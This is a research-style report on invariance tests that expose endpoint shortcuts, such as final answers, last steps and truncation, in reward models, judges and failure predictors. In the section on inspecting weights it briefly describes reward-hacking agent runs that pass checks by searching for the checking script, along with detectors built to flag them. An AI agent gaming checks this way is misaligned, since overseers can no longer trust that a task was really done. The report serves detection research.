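# Controlled Invariance Tests for Spurious Endpoint Features in Classifiers

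## What endpoint features are and why accuracy cannot expose them

A controlled invariance test checks whether a classifier depends on a feature it should ignore. The tester changes only that feature and sees whether the output changes. This report is about endpoint features, which belong to the end of an example, such as the final answer of a worked solution or the point where an AI agent's log stops.

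Process reward models, which score each step of a language model's mathematical solution, illustrate the problem. Scoring the steps is supposed to catch solutions that reach the right answer by a bad argument. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined where openly released process reward models put their lowest score. That score matters most because developers usually combine the step scores by taking their minimum or product. In four of the models, the lowest score fell on the final step, which typically holds the answer, in more than 40% of responses. The researchers concluded that process reward models had drifted towards judging the outcome instead of the process. Seven models from other developers, including those four, located the error in only 10% to 28% of solutions that combined a right answer with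 a faulty step, averaged over four sets of problems.

Neither figure establishes whether these graders base their scores on the answer. A final step sometimes deserves the lowest score, and a grader can miss an error simply because it is weak at mathematics. The question is causal, and stating it precisely requires defining a few terms.

### The terms

The literature has no settled definition of "endpoint feature", so this report uses the term to mean a feature of how an example ends or turns out. Endpoint features come in four kinds.

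- The stated answer, such as a closing line that gives the result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that when language models of 3 to 32 billion parameters read a chain of reasoning with such a line at the end, their output follows the line more than the steps above it. Where the chain has no such line, the steps carry the weight.
- The last step or turn, whatever it contains. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied benchmarks that ask which step made an agent's run fail. On runs of two video-analysis agents, a rule that always blames the final step was right 63.3% of the time, against 59.8% for the language model GPT-4.1.
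- The success status: whether a run passed its tests, won its game or ended in an error message.
- The place where the text or the reasoning stops. In another of Xu and Gao's datasets, the agent's recorded reasoning stops exactly at the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs.

The kinds overlap in practice, since the last step of a solution usually contains the stated answer.

In this report, a classifier is any system that maps an input to a label or a score. This includes reward models and other trained models, probes (small classifiers trained on a larger model's internal activations), and judges (language models prompted to grade another system's output). The input is often a trace, the written record of a model's reasoning or an agent's steps. The label is the verdict the task calls for, such as "every step is valid" or "the error is in step 7". The content is the part of the input that should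 decide the label under the task's definition. A cue is a feature that predicts the label in some dataset but is not part of the content.

Whether something is a cue depends on the task. The final answer is content for an outcome reward model, which scores final answers, and for a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end correctly. The answer becomes a cue only when the task is to judge the steps.

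A classifier relies on a cue if changing the cue changes its output, and a cue can predict the label perfectly without any classifier relying on it. For example, Zhang and colleagues deleted everything after the first step labelled wrong in each training solution, so a wrong step is always the last step of its text. A classifier that receives the whole trimmed solution could exploit this, but a model that scores each step before reading the next cannot, because nothing in the text so far shows that it is about to end.

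### Where the cues come from

Endpoint cues have at least three sources, and none requires carelessness.

Sampling is one source of misleading correlations. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) traces most of them to selection: too little data to rule out a simple wrong hypothesis, some combinations of label and cue that far outnumber others, or sampling noise. The link between answers and steps depends largely on the choice of problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) contains 3,400 model-written solutions to problems from four collections, half with right final answers and half with wrong ones, in which experts marked the earliest faulty step. Every solution with a wrong answer has a faulty step, as expected. The exceptions to the link are right answers with faulty steps, and their number grows quickly with problem difficulty.

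| Problem collection | Solutions | Right answer, faulty step | Answer and steps agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 400 | 7 | 393 |
| MATH (competition) | 1,000 | 94 | 906 |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 161 | 839 |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 1,000 | 259 | 741 |

The last column follows from the counts that Zheng and colleagues report. It is also the score of a rule that calls a solution valid whenever its final answer is correct. (The actual *ProcessBench* task is to locate the error, which this rule cannot do.) The rule is nearly perfect on school arithmetic, but it is wrong on 16% of the OlympiadBench solutions and 26% of the Omni-MATH solutions.

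Labelling is another source. Expert annotation of steps is expensive, so developers often estimate the labels. A model writes N continuations from a given step, and the step's label is the fraction that reach the reference answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that this removes the human annotator but the label still depends on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and, in one version, counted a step as correct if any of the eight succeeded. A continuation can recover from a bad step or go wrong after a good one, so the label is noisy for early steps. For the last step, the label hardly measures validity, because the answer is already written and the label mostly records whether it is right.

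Some methods don't use step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines the classifier's target as whether each prefix of a trace contains an error, so once an error occurs, every longer prefix also counts as erroneous. By that definition, a solution with one bad step is erroneous even if its answer is right. But the method trains on the trace's outcome in place of the missing step labels, and the outcome gives the wrong label for exactly the solutions in the table's third column.

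The third source is error injection. Natural failures are hard to annotate, so benchmark builders take an agent's run and plant a mistake at a known step. Who&When Pro, the benchmark behind the 310 of 311 runs, does this by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run resume. For one of its agents, a text-game player named ALFAgent, the resumed steps happen to contain no reasoning text. Xu and Gao showed that a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning text therefore finds the planted error in 99.7% of runs, without using what the text says. GPT-4.1, given the full runs, found it in 58.8%. This accident is specific to the combination of agent and injection method, because ALFAgent was the only one of the benchmark's eight text-based agent systems in which the injection made the reasoning stop at the error.

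### One thousand traces

Suppose a test set has 1,000 traces, and the task is to decide whether all the steps of a trace are valid. In 900 traces the answer and the steps agree, so either every step is valid and the answer is right, or a step is faulty and the answer is wrong. The other 100 are conflict examples, in which the cue (the answer) and the content (the steps) point to different labels. MATH is close to this, with 906 and 94. One classifier reads only the answer and calls a trace valid if the answer is right. Another reads the steps and classifies 90% of traces correctly, whether the answer is right or wrong.

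| Classifier | Right among the 900 | Right among the 100 conflicts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the answer | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Reads the steps | 810 | 90 | 90% |

If a share c of the examples are conflicts, overall accuracy is (1 − c) times the accuracy on agreeing examples plus c times the accuracy on conflicts. Testing on held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training, does not distinguish the two classifiers, because those examples normally come from the same source and have the same c. A larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same 90%. Changing c does distinguish them, because when half of the examples are conflicts, the answer reader's accuracy falls to 50% and the step reader's stays at 90%.

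The answer reader can do better than tie with a step reader. It scores 1 − c, so it beats any step reader with lower accuracy. A developer who chose between models by held-out accuracy would choose a classifier that doesn't use the steps over a step reader that is right 85% of the time. With the mix in *ProcessBench*'s GSM8K subset, a step reader would need more than 98% accuracy to beat the answer reader.

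Zhang and colleagues trained one process reward model on labels estimated from continuations and another on human step labels, then evaluated both in two ways. In the usual evaluation, the model picks the best of eight solutions and is scored on whether that solution's final answer is correct. The model trained on estimated labels did slightly better, 65.9% to 64.9%, though a plain majority vote among the eight solutions beat both. *ProcessBench* tests whether a model can locate the error in a solution. There, the model trained on estimated labels had an average F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions) of 40.1 against 56.5, despite having more than three times as much training data. The first evaluation checked only final answers, so it could not show that the model trained on human labels was much better at finding errors.

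Reporting accuracy separately on conflict examples reveals a good deal. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models graded with at least 90% accuracy when answer and reasoning agreed, but with 25% to 83% accuracy when a valid answer followed invalid reasoning. However, this method requires someone to have thought of the cue and labelled the content independently, and some datasets contain almost no conflict examples. ALFAgent's runs contain only one exception to the stopping rule. Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored between 99.7% and 100%, but a leaderboard could not show whether they compared steps or detected where the reasoning ended.

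In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the process reward model Skywork-PRM-7B located 44% of the errors in faulty MATH solutions overall but only 27% where the final answer was right. This gap could arise because the model relies on the final answer, or because errors that leave the answer intact are harder to spot. The team's own 7-billion-parameter model scored 68% on both, which is some evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out for a weaker grader. To separate the two explanations, a tester has to change the cue within a single trace, because different traces differ in many ways at once.

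### Older versions of the idea

The best-known experiment of this type tested Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described how he tested the horse. He and the horse's owner each whispered a number into the animal's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 such trials right. Pfungst repeated every trial immediately with the questioners knowing the sum, which made each one a paired comparison.

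Pfungst then found the cue. Hans started tapping when the questioner bent forward to watch the hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, as it did involuntarily at the right count. Because the cue determined where the answer ended, Pfungst could change the answer. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. Head movements to the left or right had no effect, so the horse was responding to that signal and not to movement in general.

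Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name Clever Hans to machine learning in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The standard example is an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs bore a copyright tag. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the classifier's high accuracy gave no indication of this mechanism. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that such predictors do well on their own test sets but fail in the real world, where the copyright tags are absent.

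The more general name is shortcut learning, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats Clever Hans behaviour as the same thing. A shortcut is a cue that a model has learned to use instead of the content. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls two well-known cases: a game-playing agent that learned to run right because the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right end of the level, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Ye and colleagues explain why ordinary training permits this. Training minimises the average loss over all examples, so if a cue is easier to learn than the content and agrees with the label most of the time, a model can greatly reduce the average loss by using the cue. They contrast this average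 with the worst-group loss, which is the highest loss in any group of examples that share the same label and cue. On the thousand traces, both classifiers have an average error of 10%, but the worst-group error is 100% for the one that reads answers and 10% for the one that reads steps.

Software engineers also use paired comparisons, because often nobody knows what a program's correct output is, which makes ordinary testing impossible. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen introduced in a 1998 technical report, checks a relation between two outputs instead. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234. The two sines should be equal, so any difference beyond rounding error exposes a fault. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) applies the same logic to neural networks, requiring the output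 to stay the same when a feature irrelevant to the task changes. (The "controlled invariant sets" of control theory are unrelated.) This approach is especially useful for testing graders of reasoning, because expert labels for steps are so expensive. If an edit changes only the cue, a tester can count a changed verdict as an error without knowing whether the steps were valid.

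## What an invariance test can and cannot show

Such a test rests on a simple model of where inputs come from. An input X arises from its content C, its cue E and other factors U, such as wording and layout. In a worked solution, C is the steps and E is the stated answer. The tester changes E from e to e′ and leaves C and U alone. Write X(e) for the input with the cue set to e. A classifier f that ignores the cue satisfies

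f(X(e)) = f(X(e′)).

The notation comes from causal inference, the study of what would happen if someone intervened to change one thing. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a classifier that predicts diagnoses from doctors' notes. Hospitals differ in how often they see a condition and how they format their notes, so formatting predicts the diagnosis in the training data. The causal question is whether the prediction would change if another hospital had written the note about a patient with the same diagnosis. The records contain only one version of the note, so the tester has to write the other.

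### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier counterfactually invariant to E if the equation holds for every pair of values of E and for all inputs, apart from a set with probability zero. The condition applies to each input separately, so a classifier whose verdicts change in both directions fails it even if the changes cancel out on average.

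Edited pairs are often hard to produce, so Veitch and colleagues asked how an invariant classifier would behave on ordinary data, where each input appears with only one value of the cue. They found that this depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after it is written, so the input causes the label. Suppose the cue is whether the review is positive, and people who buy books both write more positive reviews and vote more generously. The cue then predicts the votes because they share a common cause, which is whether the product is a book. An invariant classifier's output must be statistically independent of the cue, which means it predicts "helpful" equally often for positive and negative reviews.

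Star ratings of films work the other way round, because a reviewer forms an opinion and then writes text to explain it. Let the cue be the genre, and suppose that comedies have higher ratings in the dataset. An invariant classifier will still predict high ratings more often for comedies, because reviews of comedies really do express better opinions. Its output has to be independent of genre only among films with the same true rating. (This second condition also applies to the helpfulness votes if the link comes purely from how someone selected the data, and the cue has no real bearing on the label.)

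Penalising the wrong kind of dependence can harm a model. Veitch and colleagues planted a cue in product reviews by altering the words "the" and "a", then trained the language model BERT to predict the score. The score came before the text, so the right penalty was on dependence between the predictions and the cue among reviews with the same score. With that penalty, 1.4% of predictions flipped when they changed the cue. When they penalised overall dependence instead, at least 2.8% flipped and accuracy fell. On another set of reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to edits.

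In graded reasoning, the text can determine the label or the label can determine the text. Experts who annotate finished solutions, as for *ProcessBench*, read the text before they label it, while a benchmark builder who plants an error in a chosen step has picked the label first. Worked solutions also break an assumption that Veitch and colleagues list as the method's main limitation: the part of the input that the cue does not affect must be statistically independent of the cue. In a solution the steps produce the answer, so the two are strongly correlated. On the MATH solutions in *ProcessBench*, a perfect step reader would mark as valid 81% of those with right answers and none of those with wrong answers. Its verdicts would be strongly correlated with the answer even though it did not use the answer, and penalizing that dependence would make it less accurate. Comparing only solutions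 with the same label helps, but an imperfect step reader might still miss more errors where the answer is right, because those errors are subtler.

Even where an independence condition is appropriate, a classifier can satisfy it and still depend on the cue. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that when there are two possible verdicts, no set of such conditions limits how often changing the cue flips the verdict. Suppose a classifier outputs "valid" if the answer is right and the solution has an odd number of lines, or if the answer is wrong and the number is even. If half of the solutions in each group have an odd number of lines, the classifier calls half of each group valid, so its verdicts are independent of whether the answer is right. Yet changing only the answer from right to wrong always flips the verdict, which only a test on edited pairs would reveal.

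Fawkes and Evans also proved that when all variables are discrete, an invariant classifier in almost all causal models can use only the parts of the input that the cue does not affect. If the cue affects the whole input, the only invariant classifiers are constant. This is not a problem when the cue is the stated answer, since a tester can rewrite the last line and leave the steps unchanged. It would matter for a cue such as whether the model already had the answer when it started writing, which could alter every line.

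Invariance is useful when the data change. Suppose the causal relations and the overall frequency of each label stay fixed, and only the accidental link between cue and label shifts, for instance because books were rare in training and are common in use. Veitch and colleagues proved that the invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution then also has the lowest expected loss of any invariant classifier on the new one. This holds whenever the label causes the input, but requires further assumptions when the input causes the label, including that the cue's link with the label is purely accidental. The theorem applies only to comparisons among invariant classifiers, and a classifier that passes a particular test may not be invariant.

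### Three classifiers in four cells

A classifier that always gives the same output passes any invariance test. An invariance test therefore needs to be paired with a sensitivity test, in which the tester holds the answer fixed, changes the steps so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the output changes too. Combining valid or faulty steps with a right or wrong answer gives four cases, which are enough for both tests.

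| Classifier | Valid steps, right answer | Valid steps, wrong answer | Faulty steps, right answer | Faulty steps, wrong answer | Changes with the answer? | Changes with the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the steps | valid | valid | faulty | faulty | no | yes |
| Reads the answer | valid | faulty | valid | faulty | yes | no |
| Always outputs "valid" | valid | valid | valid | valid | no | no |

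Only the step reader passes both tests. The constant classifier passes invariance and fails sensitivity, while the answer reader fails both. With equal numbers of traces in each cell, both of these classifiers have 50% accuracy.

Constant classifiers occur in practice. Veitch and colleagues trained a model to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, penalizing its dependence on negation words. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same output for every input. A constant classifier can also score well on imbalanced data. Of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions in *ProcessBench*, 759 contain an error, so a program that always outputs "faulty" is right 75.9% of the time, slightly more often than the rule based on the final answer (74.1%).

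In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) study faithfulness detectors, classifiers that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer. Their definition requires a detector's verdict both to stay the same under transformations that preserve the true label and to change correctly under transformations that reverse it. They score a detector by the harmonic mean of its two success rates, multiplied by the share of traces on which it gives a verdict. A detector that always gives the same verdict meets the first requirement 100% of the time and the second 0% of the time, so it scores zero.

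The hardest cell to fill is the one for solutions with valid steps and a wrong answer, which rarely occur naturally. Zheng and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on Olympiad-level problems, and discarded them. A tester therefore has to create them by editing, and must decide whether the closing line counts as a step. If "so the answer is 12" is a step, changing a correct 14 to 12 makes that step faulty, and the verdict ought to change. The invariance test therefore makes sense only if the verdict covers just the steps above the closing line.

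Right answers with faulty steps are common. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the biases of language-model judges: the judge ignores broken reasoning and looks only at the result. Its example is a pair of arguments that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, one because 3.8 has fewer digits and the other because 0.8 is greater than 0.11. This amounts to a small sensitivity test, because the conclusion is identical and only the reasoning differs.

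### What follows from a failure and from a pass

Invariance is a claim about all inputs, so a single counterexample refutes it. If a deterministic classifier changes its output after an edit, something in that edit caused the change. This conclusion applies only to the inputs tested and to the edit as a whole, which may have changed more than the tester intended. For example, changing the final number from 14 to 12 also makes the last line disagree with the line above it, and the classifier may have responded to that mismatch.

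A change can also be noise if the classifier's output varies from run to run or from one training run to the next. One of the detectors that Mohammad and colleagues tested, based on the stability of a model's attention patterns, changed its verdict on 28.2% of transformed traces. But retraining the same detector from another random seed changed 23.2% of its verdicts on untouched traces, which left only 5 percentage points to attribute to the transformations. For the other five detectors, the transformations accounted for roughly 70% of the changes. (The paper's headline claim that over 80% of the instability is random fits only the attention-based detector.)

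A pass means that the tester detected no response to this edit on this sample. A classifier that relies on the answer could still pass. The edit may have left the same number in the second-to-last line, or the score may have moved without changing the label. The sample may also have missed the inputs where the cue matters. For example, a classifier that relies on the answer only when the steps are too hard to check would pass on school arithmetic and fail on Olympiad problems. Even zero changes in 300 pairs are compatible with a true change rate of about 1%.

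### Accuracy does not bound invariance

Mohammad and colleagues proved two theorems that make these limits more precise. The first concerns a detector that outputs a score and compares it with a threshold. Let m be the margin, the score minus the threshold. A label-preserving transformation changes some irrelevant feature, such as the length of the trace, by an amount Δ. The theorem assumes that:

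- for small changes, the score moves in proportion to the feature, by γΔ;
- Δ is as likely to be positive as negative, and is independent of the margin.

The share of verdicts that flip is then at least

½ · Pr(|m| ≤ γ|Δ|).

A verdict can flip only if the shift is at least as large as the margin, and half of the shifts point towards the threshold. Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution centred on zero. At least 19% of verdicts flip if the shift is half a standard deviation, and at least 34% flip if it is a full standard deviation.

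The formula does not include accuracy, so two equally accurate detectors can have different flip rates. Suppose one detector gives 0.9 to every faithful trace and 0.1 to every unfaithful one, while another gives 0.51 and 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, both are perfectly accurate. If an irrelevant feature randomly shifts each score up or down by 0.05, the first detector's verdicts never flip, but the second's flip half of the time. Both detectors' scores respond equally to the feature, so the absence of flips in the first doesn't mean that it ignores the feature.

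The result applies to accuracy on the original data, not on the edited copies. If an edit preserves the true label and a two-way verdict flips, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the flip rate cannot exceed the error rate on the originals plus the error rate on the copies. The answer reader from the thousand traces is wrong on 10% of the originals. If a tester reverses every answer, the reader is wrong on 90% of the copies, and all of its verdicts flip.

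The theorem's assumptions fit endpoint edits poorly. Replacing a right answer with a wrong one is not a small change, and it pushes the score towards "faulty" every time. Making equal numbers of replacements in both directions restores the symmetry, but the shifts still depend on the original scores. A classifier that uses the answer tends to give high scores to traces with right answers, and the edit lowers those scores, so more than half of the shifts are towards the threshold.

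Mohammad and colleagues checked their assumptions on six kinds of transformation. When they changed the family of the model that wrote the trace, the results narrowly missed their own cut-offs for proportionality (0.11 against 0.10) and symmetry (0.06 against 0.05), although they write that symmetry held throughout. The bound can also be very loose. With trace length as the irrelevant feature, it predicted that at least 1.9% of the attention-based detector's verdicts would flip, and 28.2% did.

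### Different mechanisms can respond alike

The second theorem applies to detectors whose only input is how a model responds to a fixed set of interventions, such as edits to its reasoning or hints in its prompt. Suppose one model uses its written reasoning and another writes reasoning it doesn't use, but both respond identically to every intervention in the set. The detector must give both models the same score, because the score is a function of those responses alone. A larger detector or more data from the same interventions would not help distinguish the models, though a wider set of interventions or access to the models' internal activations might.

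A classifier can pass both an invariance test and a sensitivity test without evaluating the steps in a trace. Suppose a tester uses two edits, one that swaps the stated answer and one that inserts an error and cuts the trace off there. A classifier that evaluates the steps will give the same output after the swap and a different output after the inserted error, but so will a classifier that only detects whether a trace stops early. To tell them apart, the tester needs another edit, such as cutting valid traces short. The remaining steps are still valid, so only the output of the classifier that detects early stopping should change.

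### The objection that a right answer is evidence

The final answer can be evidence about whether the steps are valid. Of the GSM8K solutions in *ProcessBench* with right answers, 96.5% had no faulty steps, so a right answer should make a grader who is unsure about a step more confident in it. A wrong answer is even stronger evidence that a step is faulty, because valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. A classifier may therefore fail the invariance test because it is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies.

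If the goal is accuracy on familiar data, the arithmetic supports this. Take the thousand traces again, of which 100 are conflicts, and a step reader that is right 85% of the time in both groups. The steps as read and the answer will point to different verdicts in 220 traces. In 135 of them the reader has made a mistake and the answer gives the correct verdict, and in 85 the reader has correctly spotted a conflict. So the most accurate way to combine the two signals is to follow the answer every time and ignore the steps. (A reader that also reported its confidence could do better, by overriding the answer only when it was sure.)

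But this rule gets all 100 conflicts wrong, and a step grader is supposed to catch right answers with faulty steps. The definition of the target requires invariance, even when the answer is informative. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for example, defines a process reward model's score for a solution as the probability that every step is correct. For that target, the answer helps only a grader who hasn't managed to check all the steps.

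Data alone cannot determine which target is right. Veitch and colleagues treat "spurious" as a judgement that an analyst makes for a particular use. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with a label even when changing the feature would not change the label, and that changing a feature can change the label even when the two are uncorrelated. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in language tasks the label often does depend on the suspect feature. In those cases, invariance is the wrong requirement. For instance, deleting "not" from a sentence can change whether it contradicts another.

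Some graders of reasoning should respond to changes in the final answer. The verifier in *PRISM* (2026), a language model prompted to audit solutions, scores each step, checks the final answer separately and approves a solution only if everything passes. If someone replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the overall verdict should change, but the scores for the steps above the answer should stay the same. A tester who applied the invariance test to the overall verdict would mistake this correct behavior for a fault.

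Invariance can reduce performance even where it is the right requirement. Veitch and colleagues proved that the best invariant classifier does not, in general, have the best worst-case performance, because it discards everything that the cue influences, even information that would be useful in every setting. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful, but a classifier invariant to enthusiasm cannot use that detail. The models that Veitch and colleagues trained towards invariance did somewhat worse on data like the training data.

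How strongly a right answer indicates sound reasoning varies between tasks. On Omni-MATH, only 48.2% of solutions with right answers have no faulty step, so a grader calibrated on school arithmetic would be badly overconfident there. The number of possible answers matters too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that models rarely reached right answers through invalid reasoning on 500 MATH problems. Flawed critiques were far more common when models had to choose the better of two responses, where a guess would be right half the time. They accompanied 26% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of those by a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

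A more practical version of the objection is that a grader needs to know the answer to check the steps. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that struggles to judge answers is unlikely to judge reasoning reliably, since checking many steps is usually harder than checking one result. This is a good reason to let a grader work out the answer and use it to decide where to look for mistakes, but not to let the answer decide the verdict on a step.

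There is some evidence that judging the derivation is useful. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, collected model responses to 2,500 science and engineering questions, and human annotators found that 17% of the responses reached a right answer through a flawed derivation. The team then trained Qwen3-14B-Base, rewarding only solutions with both a right answer and a sound derivation. The model scored 7 to 9 percentage points higher on three sets of competition problems than when it was trained with rewards for right answers alone. However, the experiment did not test whether the verifier that gave the rewards was invariant to the answer.

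## Finding cues by restricting the input

The easiest way for an auditor to find a cue before editing it is input restriction, which means training a simple predictor on only the suspect part of each example, such as the closing line of a solution or the number of steps in a trace. If that part alone predicts the label, the dataset contains a candidate cue.

The best-known early examples come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. "A boy is crying" follows from some premises and contradicts others, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict the label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained classifiers on only the hypotheses from ten NLI datasets. On six of them, the classifiers significantly outperformed the majority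 baseline of always predicting the most common label. Word choice and grammaticality appeared to reveal the labels.

Such a classifier is easy to build. The version in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) passes the hypothesis through ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, and turns the result into a probability for each of the three labels. It is trained as usual, but without the premise.

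### Choosing restrictions and a baseline

For a grader of traces, the obvious restricted inputs to test are the closing line, the last step, the number of steps and the success status. Metadata is also worth testing, even if the classifier will never receive it, because it can reveal how the dataset was built.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue*, tested their own benchmark by restricting the input in several ways. The task is to decide whether an AI's reply moves a distressed user in a harmful, neutral or productive direction. Half of the benchmark's 3,000 stretches of dialogue are harmful, 30% are productive and 20% are neutral. The scores below are macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 combines the share of its examples that the predictor finds with the share of the predictor's guesses of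 that label that are right. The last row follows from the label counts.

| Input to the predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Metadata, such as source dataset, label origin and template family | 0.9946 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 0.92–0.94 |
| Style, such as length, punctuation and number of turns | 0.62–0.66 |
| Nothing (always outputs "harmful") | 0.22 |

Metadata alone gave a higher score than the team's best detector, which scored 0.9353. A detector that receives only the dialogue has no access to the template family, so this result doesn't show that the detector relied on a shortcut. The word counts are more worrying, because any detector that reads the dialogue can use the words. But some of those words may reflect harmful content rather than spurious cues, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

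Han and colleagues then built a cleaner benchmark of 500 user contexts, each with one harmful, one neutral and one productive reply. Replies under every label averaged 62 tokens (word fragments) and three sentences. The metadata score fell from 0.9946 to 0.4000, though the two scores aren't directly comparable because the second task had only two labels, harmful and not harmful. The new score is no better than that of a predictor that always outputs "not harmful". With one reply in three harmful, such a predictor has an F1 of 0.8 on "not harmful" and 0 on "harmful", which averages to 0.4. Word counts still reached 0.5025, and the team's detector reached 0.6494.

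### Splitting and scoring by task

The restricted predictor needs testing on tasks absent from its training data, or it may memorise which tasks tend to fail. Even then, a good score can reflect how difficult the tasks are.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.900 over the 20 runs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. Within either task the AUC is 0.500, because all ten runs get the same score.

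On a collection of 80,036 coding runs, a similar predictor given no information from the run had an AUC of 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. The overall figure is high because more than 99.9% of the pairs it compares come from different tasks or agents. Holding out tasks doesn't remove the problem. A predictor that used only the problem description and repository name still had an AUC of about 0.60 on unseen tasks, and 0.500 within them.

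Length is one of the first endpoint features an auditor is likely to try. On another set of runs, three simple length features outperformed the best probe of the agent's internal activations by 0.03 to 0.09 in overall AUC. Within tasks, length had an AUC of 0.502 to 0.503, where 0.5 is chance, so it gave almost no information about which attempts at a task would fail. Its overall score came from predicting which tasks were hard.

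### Inspecting the weights

Once a restricted predictor beats the baseline, the auditor has to find out what it uses. This is easiest with a linear model over named features or words, because the largest weights point to the cue.

A shortcut of this sort affected one version of Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of agent runs for studying reward hacking, where an agent passes a task's checks without doing the task as intended. The dataset's builders had obtained many of the hacks by instructing agents to cheat. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) found in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that a word-count classifier given only a run's first two actions had an AUC of about 0.97 on the version where this instruction was still visible. They instead used a version in which a language model had rewritten the agents' messages to remove explicit references to hacking. Their filter still flagged 34.3% of the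 hacked runs in that version for phrases such as "authorized Red Team QA Agent", and they dropped those runs.

With a neural network, the auditor can delete one piece of the input at a time and see how the score changes. Belenky and colleagues did this with a detector they had trained on actions alone. The hacks it caught stood out because they included commands that searched for the checking script, while the ones it missed mostly contained ordinary file browsing. Searching for the checking script is part of the behaviour the detector is meant to judge, so this cue was relevant rather than spurious.

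### Leaks through length, truncation and final labels

Developers who want to predict failure early sometimes test a predictor on the first 25% of each run. The number of visible turns then reveals the run's final length (ten turns imply a total of 40), which nobody knows in deployment while the agent is still working. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor called Automata and compared this cutoff with one that stopped every run after the same number of turns, chosen to show about as much of the run. The AUC was 0.6297 with the 25% cutoff and 0.5658 with the fixed one. Final length alone scored 0.6138, so much of the predictor's apparent skill at the 25% mark probably came from revealing the final length.

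With fixed stopping points, runs that end early drop out, so later checkpoints cover a different set of runs. To check whether this explained why prediction improved with time, the team followed 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

Token limits can also turn length into a misleading feature. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) studied whether changes in a model's uncertainty during a solution predict whether its answer is right. At each step, Cochran's program had the model finish the solution five times and recorded how much the answers disagreed. When a solution had already stated its answer, the model usually had nothing to add, so the program recorded no final point. The number of points, which looks like a measure of how long the model reasoned, therefore also depended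 on whether the solution was complete. In a rerun of 100 competition problems and 100 school problems with the full text saved, 52% of the solutions that hit the token limit had the maximum of nine points, compared with 3% of the complete ones.

The 600-token limit cut off 36% of one model's solutions to the MATH-500 competition problems. Hard problems tend to produce both long solutions and wrong answers, so a predictor given only the number of points could pick up the effect of the limit. Cochran suspected that truncation also explained a correlation of 0.41 between correctness and the total fall in disagreement. Raising the limit to 1,280 tokens reduced truncation to 3.2% but did not shrink the correlation (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.57), so the leak, though real, did not explain it.

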